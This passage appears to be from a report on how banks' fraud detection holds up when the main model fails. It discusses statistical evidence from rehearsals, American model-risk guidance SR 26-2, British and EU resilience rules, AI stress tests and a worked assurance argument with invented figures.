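The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, and tests of the same system usually aren't. Suppose the switch works or fails depending on a setting that engineers change once a year. Each year's 12 monthly rehearsals then all succeed or all fail, so five years of rehearsals amount to only five independent trials, and the exact upper bound is 45% instead of 5%.

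*Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (Pande and Zeng, 2026) tests a method that approves a set of fraud rules only if the statistics support a promised level of precision or recall. When the method had 15,000 payments to check each set against, none of the 2,887 sets it approved fell short on new data. If the sets were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1%. But they came from only 400 simulated datasets, with up to eight from each, and counting each dataset once gives a bound of about 0.75%.

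Their new data also came from the same simulated source as the old data. In a larger experiment, where some of the later data had degraded scores, approved sets sometimes fell short. Pande and Zeng state that their guarantee does not cover a population that has changed, and a crisis usually changes the population.

Real outages are even less like independent trials, since one faulty patch can hit several banks in the same week and a hurried repair can cause the next failure. Unlike a private test, a publicised outage can also attract criminals.

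A bank can't learn much about how it will handle an outage from the number of payments its fallback model has scored. A model that has scored 100 million payments in the background without crashing has a very low upper bound on its crash rate per payment. But if the bank has had only two real outages in that time, it has only two trials of how the whole system, including its staff, copes with one.

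## Supervisors' rules and the case that a system is safe enough

After measuring how its fraud detection behaves in a crisis, a bank must still decide how much loss is acceptable. Supervisors, the public authorities that examine banks, influence that decision. Some of their rules apply to the models that produce fraud scores, and others apply to the services customers use, such as payments, whatever technology runs them.

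### American guidance on models

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. The other two were the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions that rely on a model's output. Bankers call the new text SR 26-2, and its full title is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes three ways to check a model, all of which apply to fraud detection:

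- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the design. For a fallback model trained without device data, a reviewer would ask which features take over from the device data, and whether the design assumes that payments in an outage resemble those on a normal day.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's output with what happened. Fraud labels arrive late, and a fallback that hardly ever runs produces no outcomes unless it also scores payments in the background.
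- **Ongoing monitoring** looks for a decline as customers, products or data change. A bank can respond with an overlay, an adjustment on top of the model's output. Adding 4.3 to the sum behind every score when fraud rises 70-fold would be an overlay.

Experts who are independent enough to object, and senior enough to get changes made, should challenge all of this work.

The same checks apply to models that a bank buys. The bank should learn how the vendor designed the model and what data it used, then keep checking the results. For stand-in processing, the bank should ask the card network for recent accuracy figures, since the one Visa advertises dates from 2019. After each outage, the bank can also use its own fraud model to score the payments that the network approved and count how many it would have stopped.

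The agencies also want banks to assess aggregate risk, the risk that several models fail together because they share data or assumptions. Suppose a main model and its fallback are each unavailable for one hour in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. If both depend on one data provider and fail only when it does, both are down for almost nine hours a year.

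SR 26-2 drops the 2011 instructions to review each model at least once a year and to identify situations in which a model becomes unreliable. It leaves the timing of reviews to the bank, and its examples of testing include later time periods and data quality but not crisis conditions. A bank can follow it closely without ever simulating the loss of a feature group during a fraud surge.

### How far the guidance binds a bank

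The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The great majority of American banks are smaller than that, but they may still find it relevant if they rely heavily on complex models. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

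That second route has narrowed. On 27 August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a final rule, issued jointly with the FDIC, on unsafe or unsound practices and on the formal criticisms that examiners send to banks. The October 2025 draft limited unsafe or unsound practices mainly to those that had materially harmed a bank's financial condition or were likely to. An outage that cost a large bank a few million dollars in fraud would probably not have met that test.

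### What it means for a fallback

SR 26-2 covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based processes that don't use such theory, as well as generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. A payment check can therefore fall outside the guidance during an outage if the bank switches to an excluded method.

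| What decides on the payment | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Main model made of decision trees | Yes |
| Fallback model trained without the lost data | Yes |
| Small built-in model | Yes, though the bank may class it as immaterial |
| Card network's stand-in model | Yes, as a vendor product, if the bank relies on it |
| Block on payments from one country | Probably not |
| Fixed limit on the amount | Probably not |
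| Language model that compares the payment with earlier ones | No |

The value limit is a borderline case of a model. A limit of £133 that a bank calculated from an estimated fraud rate and the cost of a false decline rests on an economic theory, unlike a limit of £100 that a manager picked because it is a round number. But a one-line formula is hardly "complex". If examiners counted the calculated limit as a model, the bank that worked it out carefully would face more paperwork than a bank that guessed.

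In another footnote, the agencies write that a bank's own risk management should still determine the controls for anything the guidance excludes. The rule that failed at Tesco Bank, which had a currency code in the country field, was the kind of tool the guidance excludes. A bank should therefore keep its emergency rules on the same list as its models, with an owner, a test record and an expiry date for each.

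A small built-in fallback model may get too little oversight, because SR 26-2 lets a bank oversee immaterial models more lightly, and one measure of materiality is how much business depends on the model. Suppose a fallback decides payments for only four hours a year, or 0.05% of the time, at the bank with a million payments a day and an average fraud of £200. If those four hours fall in a 70-fold fraud surge, the fallback lets through £1.4 million of fraud, almost a tenth of the £14.6 million that the main model misses in a whole normal year. The agencies advise banks to watch for conditions in which an immaterial model could become material, and an outage is such a condition for a fallback. A bank should measure a fallback's importance by the payments it would handle on the bank's worst day.

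SR 26-2 also allows a bank to use a model before validating it if the need is urgent, but the bank should tell the people affected, limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. For example, a bank that trains a new model overnight during an attack could let it approve payments only up to a set amount. This exception is a weak justification for an unvalidated fallback, though, because the bank has years to validate one before an emergency.

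In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", the term American agencies have used for AI since an executive order that autumn. It covers fraud detection among other uses and ranks risk by the consequences of a failure instead of by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that logic, a one-line emergency block that can refuse thousands of customers deserves serious attention. But the framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, so neither it nor SR 26-2 clearly covers a plain emergency rule.

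According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that banks document and test fallback processes for their more consequential systems, and monitor rare, harmful events as well as average performance. It creates no binding requirements.

Britain's equivalent principles date from 2023. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so many smaller banks are outside them too. Unlike SR 26-2, they call for banks to consider managing a complex set of decision rules like a model if the rules materially affect business decisions, even if they don't meet the definition of a model. A large British bank would therefore find it harder to argue that its emergency rules need no validation.

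### Rules that start from the service

Operational-resilience rules apply to a system whether or not it counts as a model. A British bank has to identify its important business services, such as making payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the service can suffer before it causes intolerable harm. Since 31 March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The requirement covers everything the payment service needs to work, including the main model, the fallback, the emergency rules and the analysts.

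The British authorities began this policy with a discussion paper in July 2018, two months after fraud attempts on TSB's customers peaked. One of its aims was to prevent a rise in fraud during an incident. The final rules require every tolerance to include a length of time and leave the choice of other measures largely to the bank.

A tolerance that only limits how long a disruption lasts can encourage a bank to fail open. Suppose payments stop and the bank restores them after 20 minutes without the fraud check. The disruption would count as over, but in a 70-fold surge the bank with a million payments a day would lose about £583,000 an hour. PayPal's service in Germany also kept running while its filters were off. A payment service therefore needs a second limit, such as no more than £500,000 of fraud in one incident, and probably a third on the number of genuine customers refused.

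Resilience rules also require a bank to ask whether its backup could handle real volumes. In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman question whether banks still have the staff and skills to run the manual processes in their continuity plans, because many cut those processes back when AI took over. The example bank handles about 166,700 payments in four hours. Its staff can review 3,000 a day, so checking them all by hand would take 56 days.

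The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025 and binds banks, insurers and payment firms directly. Banks must test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year, keep backup and recovery plans, and report major incidents to their supervisors in a common format. One criterion for a major incident is a loss above €100,000. At normal fraud levels, four hours without scores would cost the example bank about £33,000, well below that, but the same outage during a fraud surge would cost many times the threshold. European authorities can oversee critical technology suppliers directly. A British law allows the same, but as of April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any supplier.

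DORA covers information systems in general and sets no maximum for fraud losses or minimum for recall. A bank could pass a test of whether its fallback model starts on time even if that model then missed most of the fraud.

American regulators take a similar but weaker approach. In a paper on resilience for the largest banks, the Federal Reserve makes senior managers accountable for keeping critical operations within the bank's "tolerance for disruption", but this paper, too, is guidance.

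The EU's AI Act classes systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy as high-risk, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. High-risk systems must meet requirements on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. They must also be robust, for example through backup plans. The Act does not impose these duties on payment-fraud models.

The exception is less clear for loans. A model that learned from early defaults may reject honest people in financial difficulty, which is very close to credit scoring. A lender that relies on the exception should be able to show that its model detects deception and not just financial difficulty.

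### The stress tests that MPs asked for

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, whose recommendations are not binding, urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests and to abandon what it called a "wait and see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) describes the aim as preparing firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. Neither authority ran such tests at the time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

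The Bank has adopted part of the recommendation. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge of taking a wait-and-see approach. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and wrote that the Bank was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that in November the Bank confirmed its 2027 operational resilience stress test will include a scenario involving frontier AI, the most capable models. British authorities also planned a December 2026 exercise on coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once.

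A test of AI in financial markets, which would be closer to what the MPs described, is less certain. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but that no decision had been made. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary in *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA replied to the committee by pointing to its existing rules, a testing environment for firms and a review of AI in retail finance.

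None of this is a stress test of fraud detection. The 2027 scenario is about disruption from advanced AI and how quickly firms restore their services. A bank could recover its payment service on schedule in that exercise while its fallback model missed nine frauds out of ten, and the results would not show this unless the Bank also asked participants to estimate fraud losses. That would take fairly little extra work, because the banks will already be working out which of their systems are down and for how long.

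### Flexible guidance or binding tests

One argument for flexible guidance is that rigid rules for AI may not keep up with the technology, which is the FCA's view according to The Paypers' *FCA and Bank of England urged to adopt AI stress tests*. Breeden wrote that many firms saw no regulatory barrier to adopting AI safely, and that the industry had welcomed an approach based on outcomes. The American agencies say that the same model can carry different risks at different banks. This argument is strong for fraud detection, because a bank that depends on one device-data provider needs different fallbacks from a firm like Trustly, which connects to thousands of institutions. A law that prescribed either design would suit only one of them.

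Supervisors are also paying attention to AI even where their guidance carries no penalties. American regulators had begun asking about it in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received a set of questions and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

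Critics doubt that advice is enough. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which have spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank.

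Past incidents give the critics some support. PayPal could easily absorb the cost of its failed filters, so it had little reason to pay for a backup. Fines help, but they come late. Regulators fined TSB more than four years after its failed IT migration, and fining Bank of Ireland in 2021 for weak continuity plans did not prevent its outage two years later.

Binding rules don't guarantee good systems. Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the European Central Bank's latest annual review found cyber and technology weaknesses at 92% of the banks it supervises, and that nearly three quarters received poor scores. DORA had been in force for well over a year by then. These results could mean the rules have failed, or that they have led supervisors to look harder, but they are not evidence that a binding test fixes the problem quickly. Banks can also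 prepare for a standard test in ways that do little to help them in other crises.

The best compromise is probably to set binding requirements for results and let each bank choose its own models and rules. A supervisor would require each bank to state how much it could lose to fraud in an outage, for how long, and why it believes that figure. The supervisor could then compare the stated limits across banks and, after an outage, compare each bank's limit with its actual loss.

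### A short assurance argument

An assurance argument is a written case that a system will stay within stated limits of harm. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it and the events that would invalidate it. Engineers have long written similar documents for railways and nuclear plants. British banks already have to keep a written self-assessment of their resilience, which would be a natural place for an assurance argument about fraud detection.

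Suppose the main model fails during a 70-fold fraud surge at the bank from the earlier example, which handles a million payments a day. The bank takes ten minutes to switch to a fallback with 40% recall. After 30 minutes, having seen alerts jump, it starts asking every customer for an extra identity check that stops 90% of thieves and 10% of genuine customers. All these figures are invented.

| Minutes after the failure | Protection | Fraud losses |
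|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | None | £97,000 |
| 10 to 30 | Fallback model | £117,000 |
| 30 to 240 | Fallback model and identity check | £122,000 |
| Total | | £336,000 |

The bank would also turn away about 13,800 genuine payments. It could then write the following argument.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the main model fails for up to four hours, the bank will lose at most £500,000 to fraud and refuse at most 15,000 genuine payments |
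| Evidence | Replays of past attacks without the main model; unannounced rehearsals that time both switches; results of the identity check on confirmed frauds |
| Assumptions | Fraud stays below 70 times normal; the average fraud stays near £200; the app and text messages work; the thief is not the customer |
| Void if | The app or text service fails at the same time, or anyone changes the software behind the identity check without a new rehearsal |

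Writing down the safety case lets the bank find its weakest part. If the fallback model never starts but the identity check does, the bank loses about £496,000, just inside the limit. If the fallback model works but the identity check never starts, the bank loses £1.4 million, which is over the limit. The case depends more on the identity check, so the bank should rehearse that check most often.

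The claim holds only if the check stops at least 77% of frauds, so the evidence for the check has to be good. The check does nothing when a criminal has persuaded the real customer to pay. In Britain, such payments made up 45% of the money lost to fraud in 2025. With that share here, the check would stop only about half of all fraud, and the bank would lose roughly £830,000. The claim assumes that customers do not make the fraudulent payments themselves, and this is false often enough to defeat it. The bank could restrict the claim to payments that customers did not make, but that would leave out nearly half of the problem. It would do better to hold first payments to new recipients until the main model is back, and then recalculate both limits.

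The claim also needs a probability. If the bank has switched on the check successfully in all of 60 rehearsals, the strongest claim it could make is that it will do so in at least 19 outages out of 20, and only if the rehearsals were independent and resembled real outages.

Under the void conditions, a bank can't rely on the claim after a software update until someone repeats the rehearsal. Repeating it would be inconvenient in a year when banks are patching their systems in a hurry, but patches are a common reason that working safeguards break. If the claim becomes void during an outage, staff need a prepared next step, such as refusing every payment above £133, the cost rule's limit in a surge of this size.

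The four-hour duration also matters because losses in the example grow by £35,000 an hour after the first half hour and would reach £500,000 after between eight and nine hours. A crisis as long as TSB's needs a separate argument, with a daily limit and evidence that there are enough staff to answer the phones in the fourth week.
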